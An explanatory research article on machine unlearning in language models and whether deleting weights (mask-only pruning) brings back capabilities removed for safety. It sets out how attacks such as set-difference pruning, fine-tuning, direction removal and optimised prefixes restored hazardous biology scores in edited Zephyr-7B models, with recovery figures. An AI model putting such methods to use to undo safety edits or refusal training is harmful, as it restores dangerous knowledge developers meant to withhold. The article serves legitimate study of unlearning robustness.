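# Mask-Only Adaptation and the Recovery of Capabilities Removed from Neural Networks

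## What it means to remove a capability, and what a mask can do

Machine unlearning is the practice of editing a trained neural network so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. It grew out of privacy law, under which people can ask a company to delete what it holds about them. Developers now also use it for safety, to remove knowledge about pathogens or cyberattacks from a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot. Such an edit can fail in several ways. In one, someone may bring the lost capability back just by switching off parts of the network. If the edit worked by adding something that blocks the knowledge, switching off the block makes the knowledge usable again. Switching off the right parts might also create the capability from remaining parts that never held it. The open questions are how much capability these two routes can recover, and which claims of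 lasting removal remain true when someone tries them.

The question matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own machines can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the point that developers lose control once the weights are out. The second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A developer who wants to keep a capability from the public therefore has to remove it from the network before release, and "remove" needs a careful definition.

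### Weights, neurons and two ways of changing them

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic, and training finds good values for them. A small language model has about seven billion weights. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of neurons. Knowledge is stored in the way many weights act together, and the same weights serve many purposes, so no single weight holds a fact as a spreadsheet cell does.

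Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes many weights, most of them only slightly. Nearly all unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning. Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged, usually to reduce memory use or make the model run faster. The adversary considered here can only prune.

### What unlearning methods optimise

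An unlearning method starts with a forget set, the data whose influence it should remove, and usually a retain set, data on which the model should still do well. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the edited model should behave like one trained only on the retain set. Developers could train such a model from scratch, but this is too expensive for a large model, so they approximate the result.

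The oldest approximation is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a penalty that is high when the model gives low probability to the correct next word. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set by taking steps in the opposite direction, but it has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues analyzed a simple classifier and found that the updates stay about as large after the model has stopped predicting the forgotten answer, so the weights keep moving further from their original values. In their tests on a language model, general performance soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

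Gradient difference adds a counterweight. In the notation of Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, it minimises

−L(forget set) + L(retain set),

so each step that raises the loss on the forget set also has to answer for the loss on the retain set. This helps, though the two pull against each other, because what the model should forget and what it should keep share weights.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) goes after the collapse directly. Let r be the probability that the edited model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

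(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer picks. This loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the loss of gradient ascent can fall for ever. Differentiating it shows what has changed: each step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the multiplier is 1. With β set to 1, an answer that has become ten times less likely gets a multiplier of about 0.18, and one that has become a hundred times less likely about 0.02. The method stops pushing where it has already succeeded. As β shrinks towards zero the multiplier stays near 1 for longer, and in the limit NPO is gradient ascent again. Developers often add a retain loss here too. A weakness remains, which Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe as a squeezing effect: probabilities must add up to one, so probability taken from the exact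 answer goes elsewhere, and some of it goes to paraphrases of that answer.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output alone and works on the middle of the network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it. They pick a layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout. On hazardous text, training drags the activations at that layer (the numbers that its neurons pass on) towards c·u, a long vector in the random direction, and the later layers can then make little of them. On harmless text, a second term holds the activations close to what the original model produced. The loss is

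average of ‖h − c·u‖² on the forget set + α · average of ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set,

with h for the edited model's activations, h₀ for the original's, and α to set the balance.

Li and colleagues found that RMU needs to update only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. Every weight outside those layers therefore keeps the value it had when the model still gave hazardous answers. NPO and gradient difference can change weights anywhere in the network, and a mask cannot restore the original values because it can only delete weights.

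### What the scores measure

Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. One is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper as RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test knowledge close to what an attacker would need, because publishing the truly dangerous facts would itself be a hazard. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, originally scored 63.7% on the biology questions and 44.0% on the cybersecurity ones. RMU reduced those scores to 31.2% and 28.2%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

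A score at chance means that, under one way of asking, the option the model rates most probable carries no information about which option is right. The model might still answer correctly when asked another way, and its earlier layers might still compute the answer. A score well below 25% would suggest that some knowledge remains, because a model needs information about the right answers to avoid them so reliably. A score near chance can also be better than guessing. On the 1,273 biology questions, a guesser would score within about two and a half points of 25% nineteen times in twenty, and 31.2% is outside that range. Li and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the answer off the network's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. Later attacks nonetheless recovered most of what RMU had seemed to remove.

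TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, measures unlearning with invented facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned models on all of them. Because the authors are fictional, no model could have been trained on them before. The task is to make a fine-tuned model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The benchmark is valuable because it takes little compute to produce a baseline that was never trained on the forgotten authors. Fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors produces the model that unlearning is supposed to imitate.

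To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct one, adjusted for length. They then test whether the ratios from the unlearned model and the never-trained model could come from the same distribution, and call the p-value "forget quality". A value under 0.05 means that the test can still distinguish the two models, and none of the four methods they tried got above 0.05 on the 1% task. TOFU's standard is therefore likeness to a model never trained on the data, rather than a chance score. This is stricter in principle, though a high p-value shows only that one test on one statistic found no difference. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses this measure.

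Shankar and colleagues define true forgetting by the TOFU standard, which requires a model to be equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They reviewed work up to mid-2026 and found no family of methods that meets this standard.

### The mask-only adversary

Write θ for the list of all the weights in a model and f(x; θ) for its output on an input x. A mask m is a list of the same length made up of zeros and ones. The masked model is

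f(x; θ ⊙ m),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A mask-only adversary is someone who may choose m and may do nothing else to the model. The notation comes from research on lottery tickets, small subnetworks that do the work of a large network. *You are caught stealing my winning lottery ticket!* (2021) defines a subnetwork in just this way.

Under this rule, a weight of 0.8 can only stay at 0.8 or become 0. A weight that is already 0 stays at 0, so the adversary cannot restore a weight that the developer zeroed before release. The adversary can switch off a whole neuron by zeroing all the weights that lead out of it. The mask must also be the same for every input. Otherwise, the adversary could choose a different mask for each question, and the choice of mask could encode the answer.

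The restriction limits individual weights more than it limits what they compute together. Suppose a neuron receives two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights 3 and −2, so their weighted sum is 1. Deleting the first weight changes the sum to −2, reversing its sign even though no weight has changed sign. A model with d weights has 2^d possible masks, which is an enormous number when d is seven billion.

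The definition lets the adversary find the mask by any method, including running the model as often as they like, using any data, and computing gradients. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) learns a mask for ordinary, non-adversarial purposes by freezing every weight of a language model and using the usual training loss to learn which ones to drop. Such a search can take as much compute as fine-tuning, or more.

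An obvious objection to focusing on masks is that anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune them, and fine-tuning works. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, trained an RMU-edited Zephyr on ten examples from the retain set, which by construction excludes the hazardous material, and its score on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6%. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared several newer methods from a common starting point of about 40% on WMDP, and a short relearning attack, meaning further training on the removed subject, weakened every one of them. Developers plan for such attacks. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described how the company had trained its own open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to estimate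 the worst case. An attacker with a graphics card has no reason to use only masks, so an edit that resists every mask but can be undone by an hour of fine-tuning would not stop them.

The restriction to masks is useful as a diagnostic test. When a model relearns a capability from hazardous text, it is hard to tell how much it recovered and how much the text taught it afresh. Łucki and colleagues point out that an attack that leaves the weights unmodified can reach only knowledge that survived the attempt to remove it. A mask modifies the weights by deleting some of them, so that guarantee does not automatically apply. But a mask comes closer to it than fine-tuning does, because every remaining weight keeps the value the developer released.

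The other reason is that people impose masks by accident. Someone who prunes a downloaded model to fit a cheaper machine is choosing a mask, even if they know nothing about unlearning. The simplest rule zeroes a chosen percentage of the weights, taking those smallest in magnitude. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets* (2021) writes this rule in the same notation. Pruning methods that also adjust the remaining weights to compensate fall outside the definition. If routine pruning to save memory can undo a safety edit, the developer needs to know that even when there is no attacker.

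### Uncovering and building

A mask can bring a capability back in two ways. One is uncovering, in which the mask deletes a suppressor, a part of the network that blocks a capability still present in the weights. Suppose a neuron must output 3 for the model to answer some question correctly, and before the edit, one path through the network delivered that 3. The edit left this path alone but added a second one that delivers −3, so the total is now 0. The second path is the suppressor, and a mask that deletes it restores the 3.

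Suppose a neuron has four inputs, each equal to 1, and weights 0.3, −1.2, 0.7 and 2.1, so its output is 1.9. A new task requires an output of 1.0, which training never targeted for this neuron. If a mask keeps the first and third weights and removes the others, the output is exactly 1.0. This counts as building the answer, because selecting the weights produced it and no hidden path already carried it.

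In both examples the adversary drops terms from a sum, so the arithmetic alone is not enough to distinguish them. The difference is that the useful structure came from earlier training in the first example and from the search for the mask in the second.

A mask can build a capability in a network that never had it. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) showed that large networks contain small subnetworks that train well on their own. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) kept the weights random and searched only for good masks, which they named supermasks. One such network reached 86% on MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, where guessing gets 10%. Its random weights contained no knowledge of digits for the mask to uncover. Theorems on strong lottery tickets, which are subnetworks of a random network that perform well without training, prove that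 a large enough random network contains an accurate subnetwork for a given target. Masks do better still when the weights already carry knowledge of language. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) matched fine-tuning on a range of language tasks by learning masks alone.

A real mask can partly uncover a capability and partly build it, but the two have different implications for the developer. Uncovering shows that the edit left the knowledge in place. Building may show only that the network is large and that the adversary already had the data to guide the search, in which case the same method might also work on a model that never saw the hazardous material.

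### The recovered share

Comparing attacks across models takes a common scale. The recovered share is

(score after the attack − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning).

The recovered share is 0 when the attack achieves nothing and 1 when it restores the original score. In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, the unedited Zephyr scored 64.4% on the biology questions. RMU lowered the score to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set raised it to 62.4%, so the recovered share is 32.5/34.5, or 94%. NPO lowered the score by almost the same amount, to 29.5%, but the same fine-tuning raised it only to 47.4%, which gives a recovered share of 17.9/34.9, or 51%.

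The measure becomes less reliable when the edit had little to remove. In the original RMU experiments, the gap was 32.5 points in biology but only 15.8 in cybersecurity, so one point of noise moves the share by about three percentage points in biology and six in cybersecurity.

The formula can also count the wrong thing as recovery. On TOFU, Maini and colleagues report ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct one. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.98 after training on facts about the invented authors, but it had scored 0.36 before that training just by writing plausible sentences. Suppose a clumsy edit reduces the trained model's output to gibberish, with a score of 0.10, and an attack brings the score back to 0.36. The formula would give a recovered share of about 30%, even though the attack restored only the ability to write plausible sentences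 and no knowledge of the invented authors.

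## How an edit can hide a capability that deletion brings back

A model that holds a single fact can show how uncovering works. Its last step adds up what each neuron contributes to the correct answer and turns the total, z, into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z). The neurons that carry the fact contribute 4.0, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98. An unlearning edit then adds one neuron that contributes −6.0 whenever this question comes up. The total drops to −2.0 and the probability to 0.12, so anyone who tests the model by asking the question will conclude that it has forgotten the fact. But the neurons that carry the fact have not changed. A mask that zeroes the new neuron returns the total to 4.0 and the probability to 0.98, so the recovered share is 1.

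An edit could instead weaken the original path until it contributes 0.1 rather than 4.0, which gives a probability of 0.52. The adversary can keep the 0.1 or delete it, and deleting it gives a score of 0 and a probability of 0.50. No deletion restores the fact, because the values that produced 4.0 are gone from the weights. In a large network, some other selection of weights might happen to add up to 4.0, but that would be building the capability rather than recovering it. Weakening the path therefore withstands a mask, although it looks like the less effective edit when judged by its outputs, because it leaves the correct answer more probable.

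Many edits probably both weaken the path and add a suppressor. Suppose an edit shrinks the path to 2.5 and adds a suppressor that contributes −4.5. The probability is again 0.12, and deleting the suppressor raises it to 0.92. The recovered share, computed on probabilities, is 93%, even though the path has lost more than a third of its strength.

Fine-tuning also adds no neurons, so a real suppressor is usually a neuron that did something else before. If it originally supplied 0.5 of the total of 4.0 and the edit changed its contribution to −5.5, deleting it brings the total back only to 3.5. The model also loses whatever the neuron did for other questions.

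### Wrappers in a network that counts letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea that fine-tuning tends to leave a capability in place and cover it with something small, which they call a wrapper, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They needed a capability they could define exactly, so they trained a small transformer (the type of network used for language models) of about three million weights on strings of letters. One of its tasks was to count how often a given letter occurred in the last 40 positions. In the most lopsided version, 999 of every 1,000 counting questions in pretraining were about the letter a, and one was about b.

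They then fine-tuned the network to count b's, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The network could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one, and it learned to do this. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ (which sets how far each training step moves the weights), it was right on 100% of these strings and on 0% of strings where the two counts were unrelated. It also seemed to have lost its ability to count a's, since its accuracy at that task on ordinary strings had fallen from 100% to 17.5%.

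If the network was still counting a's and then altering the result, deleting the alteration should bring the old answers back. Jain and colleagues looked for the alteration with a pruning rule. They measured the loss L on the original task, computed the product w · ∂L/∂w for each weight w, and zeroed the neurons with the largest products. The rule works because setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so removing weights with large products should reduce the loss the most. They changed no other weights, so the result is strictly a mask, but finding it requires correctly answered examples of the old task.

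In networks fine-tuned at a low learning rate, zeroing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's. Performance on the new task fell at the same time, as expected if those neurons were the wrapper. So few deletions are unlikely to have created a counting procedure from scratch.

A second set of experiments gives stronger evidence of where the skill came from. Jain and colleagues used Tracr, which converts a written program into transformer weights, to compile a network that counts a's by construction. After they fine-tuned it on rigged strings, deleting a single weight raised its accuracy at counting a's by over 60%. They also checked that the pruned network still gave a range of counts, because a network that always gives one common answer can score well by luck.

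Whether pruning revived the old skill depended mainly on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Pretraining used a rate of 10⁻³, and the fine-tuning runs used 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁶, pruning revived the skill whether or not the fine-tuning data contained the shortcut. At 10⁻⁵, it worked only if at least some of the data contained the shortcut, and at 10⁻⁴ only if all of it did. In the compiled network, the single-weight result likewise appeared only after training on rigged data. After fine-tuning that network at a very high rate, 10⁻¹, Jain and colleagues could not revive the skill even by gentle retraining.

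The result also depended on how much the network had already learned about b's. When b-questions had been common in pretraining and the fine-tuning rate was low, the network still counted a's with more than 97% accuracy, so there was no hidden skill to recover. At the highest rate, such networks did learn an "inhibitor", the paper's term for a wrapper that blocks the old skill. Pruning then only partly restored the skill, mainly in the networks with the longest pretraining, and only if the fine-tuning data had been free of the shortcut.

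Small training steps cannot move the weights far, so training finds a small addition that changes the output. With larger steps, or with no such shortcut available, training can rewrite the path that produces the capability. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) isolated this dependence in a network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reporting one feature. When they froze the compressing part during this training, restoring the old value of a single bias (a constant added to a neuron's sum) raised the network's ability to detect the feature from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When that part could learn at the same rate as the rest, the same repair left detection at 0.501. A mask could only set the bias to zero, not restore its old value, so this repair is related to the mask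 attack but is not an instance of it.

Samanta and colleagues also found that training can erase a target without penalizing it. When they trained only the other 15 outputs, the target's contribution to the four numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, because its signal interfered with theirs. The retain loss in an unlearning method might therefore cause some of the erasure. But a more flexible classifier still detected the feature at 0.718, so a failed repair did not mean that the information was gone.

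In language models, the strength of the edit seems to matter in a similar way. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tested models at points along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. The models first stopped reproducing the forgotten text word for word, and lost the knowledge behind it only further along. Training does not follow a straight line, so this is suggestive at best, but it would mean that a light edit is more likely than a heavy one to leave knowledge that a mask can recover.

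Jain and colleagues' result has a larger gap for anyone interested in unlearning, because the networks they pruned had lost the old task only as a side effect of learning a new one. In their closest imitation of unlearning, they trained a network to give wrong answers about the number of a's. They reported that retraining quickly restored the skill and that simple classifiers could still read the count from the network's activations, but they did not report pruning this network. They also found quick relearning in small language models trained on children's stories.

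### Suppressing neurons in unlearned language models

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppressors in models that had gone through actual unlearning. They took a three-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and made it forget facts about celebrities. They used five methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and direct preference optimisation, which here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. For each neuron they computed an attribution score,

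A = h · ∂P/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activation and P the probability of the correct answer. A positive score means that the neuron pushes the probability up, and a negative score that it pushes it down.

The researchers measured each neuron's positive and negative influence separately. For each question, a neuron's positive influence was its highest score across the words of the input, and its negative influence was its lowest. They then compared the original model with the unlearned one. Erasing a capability should reduce positive influence, while hiding it should add negative influence. Summed over the most affected neurons, the added negative influence was considerably larger than the lost positive influence for most of the models. The researchers call the neurons responsible for it "spurious unlearning neurons".

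To locate these neurons, they broke down the changes for gradient difference by layer and component. Positive influence fell only in the last layers. The new negative influence appeared mainly in the queries and keys of the attention mechanism. Attention compares a word's query with the keys of earlier words, and the better the match, the more it copies of the earlier word's value, which carries the content. *SIEVE* (2026) uses a small example to show that suppressing a key or a query changes how much of each value is copied but leaves the values themselves available.

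Whether a mask can repair the routing depends on how the edit broke it. Suppose attention chooses between two words, and the word that carries the fact has a match score of 3 while the other has 0. The fact-carrying word then gets 95% of the attention. If the edit makes another component of the query contribute −6, that share falls to 5%, and deleting the component restores it to 95%. If the edit instead flips the original component from 3 to −3, deleting it only brings the score to 0 and the share to 50%. Half of the word's content would get through, which might or might not be enough for the model to answer.

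Prompting experiments also suggest that unlearning affects routing. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from the key words in a question. Emphasising those words in the prompt recovered about twice as much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge as repeatedly sampling answers did.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether the knowledge could return by retraining the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and testing them on the rest. The test kept only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, so accuracy started at 0%. It rose to 68% for models unlearned with gradient ascent, 53% for RMU, 48% for gradient difference, 32% for direct preference optimisation and 18% for NPO. The questions had three options, so guessing would score about 33%, and the last two results are not evidence of recovery.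 Neither are the scores of 14% to 33% that the five methods produced after retraining on ordinary instructions unrelated to the forget set. The forget set was only 5% of 664 questions, so each percentage is based on about twenty questions.

The same test on TOFU's invented authors gave a clearer result for RMU. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 90% originally, 14% after unlearning and 88% after retraining.

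Retraining can undo a suppressor, but it can also strengthen a weakened path, in the toy case by raising the 0.1 back towards 4.0, so fast relearning is compatible with either kind of edit. The attribution scores suggest that a mask could expose what these five methods hid, because −A is the first-order estimate of how zeroing a neuron changes the probability. Deleting a neuron with a strongly negative score should therefore raise the probability. Jain and colleagues chose their neurons with nearly the same product and tested the effect by deleting them, but Yang and colleagues did not delete any neurons.

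### Whether attribution scores show what neurons cause

The result therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and there are reasons to doubt it. A gradient describes the effect of a small change in an activation, whereas deletion sets the activation to zero. In the toy model, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is P(1 − P). Before the edit, P is 0.98 and the slope is only 0.018, so the path that carries the fact gets an attribution of 4.0 × 0.018, or 0.07. Deleting that path would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.50, a drop nearly seven times as large. The slope can even be exactly zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the attribution is zero, although setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

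This flattening affects the comparison Yang and colleagues rely on. When a model is confident, the neurons that hold its knowledge get small scores. The measure counts lost positive influence only until a neuron's influence reaches zero, so the loss can never exceed those small scores, whereas added negative influence has no such limit.

The imbalance can even reverse the classification. Suppose the path contributes 4.5 and an unrelated neuron has always contributed −0.5, for a total of 4.0. An edit then completely removes the path and changes nothing else. The score falls to −0.5, where the slope is 0.235, and the unrelated neuron's attribution goes from −0.01 to −0.12 even though the neuron hasn't changed. By this measure, the edit removed 0.08 of positive influence and added 0.11 of negative influence, so a pure erasure would be classified as mostly hiding. Yang and colleagues were somewhat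 surprised that positive attributions also grew after gradient difference, which a steeper slope would also produce.

Experiments on real models confirm that the approximation can be poor. In activation patching, researchers replace one activation, run the rest of the network and record what changes. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates correlated weakly with the measured effects, with an R² of 0.27, and were typically about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching misses many important components, especially queries and keys, because they feed into a function that is nearly flat when attention is concentrated on one word. This is a problem for a finding located in the queries and keys. If attention in the original model was concentrated and the edit spread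 it out, the scores there would grow even if the neurons had not changed what they do.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. To flag the error, they proposed dividing the size of the leading term the estimate omits by the size of the estimate. A ratio near 1 means the estimate's size or even its sign may be wrong. The ratio is about 1.9 for deleting the path in the original toy model.

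An earlier account of direct preference optimisation also attributed its effect to too few neurons. It held that the method makes a model less toxic mainly by damping a small group of "toxic" neurons, but when *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) patched those neurons, they accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

Part of the evidence for the finding does not depend on gradients, so these doubts do not overturn it. Yang and colleagues also decoded the intermediate layers of the unlearned model to test whether each layer favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one. After gradient difference, layers 18 to 27 favoured the correct answer only about 20% of the time, whereas a model without the knowledge would do so nearly 50% of the time. This below-chance rate suggests that the knowledge was still there and that something in those layers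 was suppressing it. They also found that penalising the growth of negative attributions during unlearning made models more resistant to retraining. Suppression is therefore likely in these models, at least for gradient difference. It is still unclear how much of each edit suppression accounts for, and whether the neurons with the worst scores are the ones to delete.

### What happens when researchers intervene directly

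In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) made two seven-billion-weight models forget well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter. Instead of using attribution, they then put parts of the original models back to see which parts restored the answers. In the feed-forward layers, they distinguished value vectors, which store content, from coefficients, which determine how strongly each vector counts for a given input. Restoring the value vectors recovered less than 0.001 on a scale where 1 is full recovery, so the edit had evidently left the stored content alone. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers recovered 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together recovered over 0.9.

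This supports the view that unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge more than what it stores. The decisive change here was in the late feed-forward layers, whereas Yang and colleagues found it in the queries and keys. The two studies used different models, facts and measurement methods, so the location may vary.

Even when the content is intact, a mask can recover it only if deletion can undo the way the edit hid it. If the edit raised a coefficient so that an unhelpful vector outweighs the answer, a mask can delete that vector. If the edit lowered the coefficient of the vector that holds the answer, no deletion at that point can raise it again. Hong and colleagues restored the original values, which reverses both kinds of change, so their experiment cannot show which one the edit made. The score introduced in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee,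 Kim and Jo, 2026) has the same limit. They copy the unlearned model's activations into the original model, layer by layer, and measure how well the original can still produce the answer from them. This is a causal test of whether the knowledge survives inside the network, but it uses the original model to decode the activations, and a mask-only adversary has only the edited one.

An experiment on RMU in *Representational Inertia* (2026) comes closer to deletion. It swapped whole layers between the original and unlearned models and tested them on the WMDP biology questions. The original model scored 65.0% and the RMU model 30.3%. Restoring just one of the three edited layers raised the RMU model's score to 63% in the best case, recovering 94% of the loss. Putting a single edited layer into the original model did no damage, and it took all three to bring the score down to 30%. The edit works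 only when all three layers act together, so an attacker who disrupts one may not have to undo the others.

The same experiments included an intervention that used nothing from the original model. In a model unlearned with an RMU-type edit, the average difference between activations on biology questions and on general-knowledge questions gives a direction associated with the forgotten topic. Removing such a direction from the unlearned model recovered part of the lost score without harming general knowledge, while random vectors of the same size had no effect.

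Uncovering predicts that removing something can bring knowledge back, as happened here. But this intervention subtracts a vector from the activations, and a mask would have to achieve the same effect by zeroing weights. Less concentrated edits would also be harder to reverse with a mask. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, had lowered the score only to 46.0%. Restoring the best single layer raised it to 55%, and getting back to 62–64% generally required restoring eight consecutive layers. A mask against such an edit would have to find suppressors in many layers at once, if the edit works through separate suppressors at all.

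## Pruning aimed at unlearned knowledge

The most direct way to test whether deleting weights can undo unlearning is to delete some from an unlearned model and retest it. Łucki and colleagues did this with three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose in all three, in one from 29.9% to 54.0%. A model with seven billion weights has too many possible masks to try them all, so this kind of attack needs a way to estimate, with little compute, which weights to delete.

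### Importance scores and set difference

An importance score estimates how much one weight matters to one behaviour. Researchers often use the product with which Jain and colleagues found the wrappers in their letter-counting network,

s = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is now the loss on texts that call for the behaviour. This rough estimate of what zeroing a weight would do is cheap, because one backward pass through the network yields the gradient for all the weights at once.

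Set difference pruning scores every weight twice, once for its importance to the target behaviour and once for its importance to general ability, and deletes the weights that rank high for the target but not for general ability. One score is not enough because many of the weights that matter most when a model answers a question about viruses are also needed to read English, and deleting those would ruin the model. Wei and colleagues introduced the technique in 2024 in their research on the fragility of refusal training, which teaches chat models to turn down harmful requests.

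Suppose an unlearned model scores the correct answer by adding up the contributions of four weights, and gives that answer when the score is above zero. Because the score is a plain sum, each weight contributes exactly its value times its gradient, and deleting the weight removes that contribution.

| Weight | Value | Contribution on a hazardous question | Contribution on an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
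| A | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| C | −2.5 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | | −3.0 | 4.8 |

Weight A carries the hazardous fact, and weight C suppresses it. C and D each lower the hazardous total by more than 1, but D also adds more than 1 to the ordinary total, so the set-difference rule deletes only C. The hazardous total rises to 2.0, the model answers correctly, and the ordinary total stays at 4.8. Set difference recovers less than deleting both weights would, but it protects the rest of the model. Deleting D as well would have raised the hazardous total to 3.5 and cut the ordinary total to 2.3.

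SNIP, the score that Łucki and colleagues used, keeps the size of the product and drops its sign. With a cutoff of 1, A, C and D would count as important to the hazardous question. If the mask spares D and deletes A and C, the total is −1.0. The model still fails, because the mask has removed the fact along with its suppressor. A stricter cutoff of 4 selects only C and succeeds. Strict cutoffs should often work on an edited model, since an edit that hides an answer has to more than cancel the weights that support it. They should work less well when an edit spreads the suppression over many weights, each smaller than the weights it cancels.

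### Three edited versions of Zephyr-7B

Łucki and colleagues pruned a model edited with RMU, another with NPO plus a retain loss, and a third they had trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to refuse questions on hazardous topics. The DPO model represents ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to withhold knowledge without trying to remove it. The masks deleted 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model.

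They also attacked the same models in three other ways. They fine-tuned them on five examples from the forget set. They computed the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations at each layer, and removed that direction while the unlearned model ran. And they optimised a text prefix that, when added to a question, makes the unlearned model behave more like the original. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, with the recovered share in brackets. The original model scored 64.4%.

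| Edit | After the edit | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Removing directions | Optimised prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 54.0% (70%) | 62.4% (94%) | 64.7% (101%) | 53.9% (70%) |
| NPO | 29.5% | 40.4% (31%) | 47.4% (51%) | 45.1% (45%) | 46.0% (47%) |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.4% (62%) | 57.3% (81%) | 50.7% (62%) | 49.0% (58%) |

Pruning recovered a substantial share in every case, and the smallest gain, 10.9 points for NPO, is far more than chance would produce on 1,273 questions. The share recovered was larger for RMU than for refusal training, although only RMU is meant to remove knowledge. The percentages of deleted weights are small, but 0.9% of seven billion weights is more than 60 million. Łucki and colleagues did not report results for deleting the same number of weights at random, which would have been a useful control.

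The masks brought back hazardous biology in particular, since the biology score rose without a comparable rise in general accuracy. MMLU went from 57.1% to 56.5% for RMU, from 52.1% to 50.0% for NPO and from 49.7% to 50.4% for DPO. Other attacks can raise scores on forgotten material by repairing a damaged model in general. In a relearning test in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a Zephyr model badly damaged by gradient ascent gained 16.5 points on the forgotten material, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%, so much of the gain probably came from the general repair.

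Fine-tuning scored seven or eight points higher than pruning on each model. Removing directions is harder to compare with pruning, because Łucki and colleagues used the original model to compute the directions, and a mask-only adversary doesn't have it. Pruning did not need the original. When they computed the directions from the unlearned model alone, by contrasting its activations on hazardous and harmless text, RMU reached 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on which harmless text they used. That is about what pruning achieved, but general ability fell further, with MMLU dropping to between 52% and 54%. For NPO, the same procedure did better than pruning on biology, at 42.2% or 49.4%, but lowered MMLU to 42.4% or 45.4%. An adversary without the original model would therefore have reason to choose pruning, at least against RMU.

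The low figure for NPO led Łucki and colleagues to suggest that the method shows signs of deep unlearning, but their fine-tuning results limit this claim. After training on 1,000 examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, all three models fully recovered their biology scores. Most of the knowledge NPO had hidden was therefore still easy to recover, and the 31% that pruning recovered is a lower bound on what the weights held.

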